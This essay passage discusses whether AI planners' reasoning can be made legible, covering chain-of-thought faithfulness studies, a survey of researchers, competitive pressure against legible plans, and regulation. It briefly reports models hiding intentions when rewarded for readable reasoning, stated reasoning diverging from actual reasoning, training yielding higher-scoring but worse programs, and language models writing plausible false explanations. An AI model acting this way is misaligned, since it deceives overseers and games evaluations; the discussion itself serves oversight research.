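Longer stated reasoning doesn't necessarily match a model's actual reasoning more faithfully. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a finding that unfaithful reasoning tends to be longer, and another that training models for consistency can narrow the gap between their stated and actual reasoning. The paper notes that earlier tests mostly covered commercial models or a single family of open ones, and it extends them to 12 publicly downloadable open-weight models from nine families.

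A company could reward its planner for readable reasoning, but Kirchner and colleagues warn that this might make the model less capable and more likely to hide its intentions. They preferred to leave the reasoning as it was and train a translator to make it readable. The company's managers could then read the translation, but it might not give the planner's real reasons. Those might be in the original reasoning, in a form nobody could read.

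AI researchers already doubted this before most of these results. In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. It asked some of them whether users of typical state-of-the-art systems in 2028 would be able to know the "true reasons" for a system's choice. That meant the AI would correctly explain its internal decision-making in a way humans can understand, even if the decision was wrong. Only about 20 per cent thought this more likely than not.

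### Whether anyone would pay for it

Plans that serve people need clear instructions and usable results, but the planner's reasons could stay opaque. Passengers need to understand the map of an underground railway, but not why the planner put a tunnel under one street instead of another. Similarly, a clerk can place an order without knowing how the planner chose the target stock. The earlier example of a city that its residents couldn't make sense of suggested that plans that serve people may have to stay legible. That argument works best for the parts people use.

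Some people will want the reasons as well. A patient whose doctor recommends removing a kidney will ask why, even if she doesn't fully understand the answer. Weld also cites the European Union's data-protection law as giving citizens a right to an explanation. But the pump company's customers mostly want their pumps on time and are unlikely to ask about the production schedule.

Competition could also push companies to stop asking for plans people can follow. Suppose two companies sell pumps for 100 dollars each. One follows an opaque plan, and each pump costs it 90 dollars. The other insists on a plan its managers can follow, which raises its cost per pump by 6.5 per cent, the same increase as in the rover simulation, to 95.85 dollars. Its profit per pump is then 4.15 dollars instead of 10. If the first company cuts its price to 95 dollars, the second can't match it without losing money.

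This assumes that the opaque plan is better. In the programming test, ordinary training produced programs that scored better but were worse. Requiring a plan that makes sense to managers could also protect a company from failures like the runaway buying after Ecuador's earthquake.

A company sees a rival's lower prices every day, but it can't see the disasters it has avoided. If the disaster comes once in 20 years, the company with the opaque plan may have driven its careful competitor out of business long before then. Competition would then reward dropping the requirement that people can follow the plan, even where keeping it was the better choice.

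A law could remove this disadvantage by requiring every company to use plans its managers can follow, although rivals in other countries might be exempt. Regulators would also need a way to tell whether an explanation was true. If they accepted any convincing explanation, companies could keep their opaque plans and have a language model write one.
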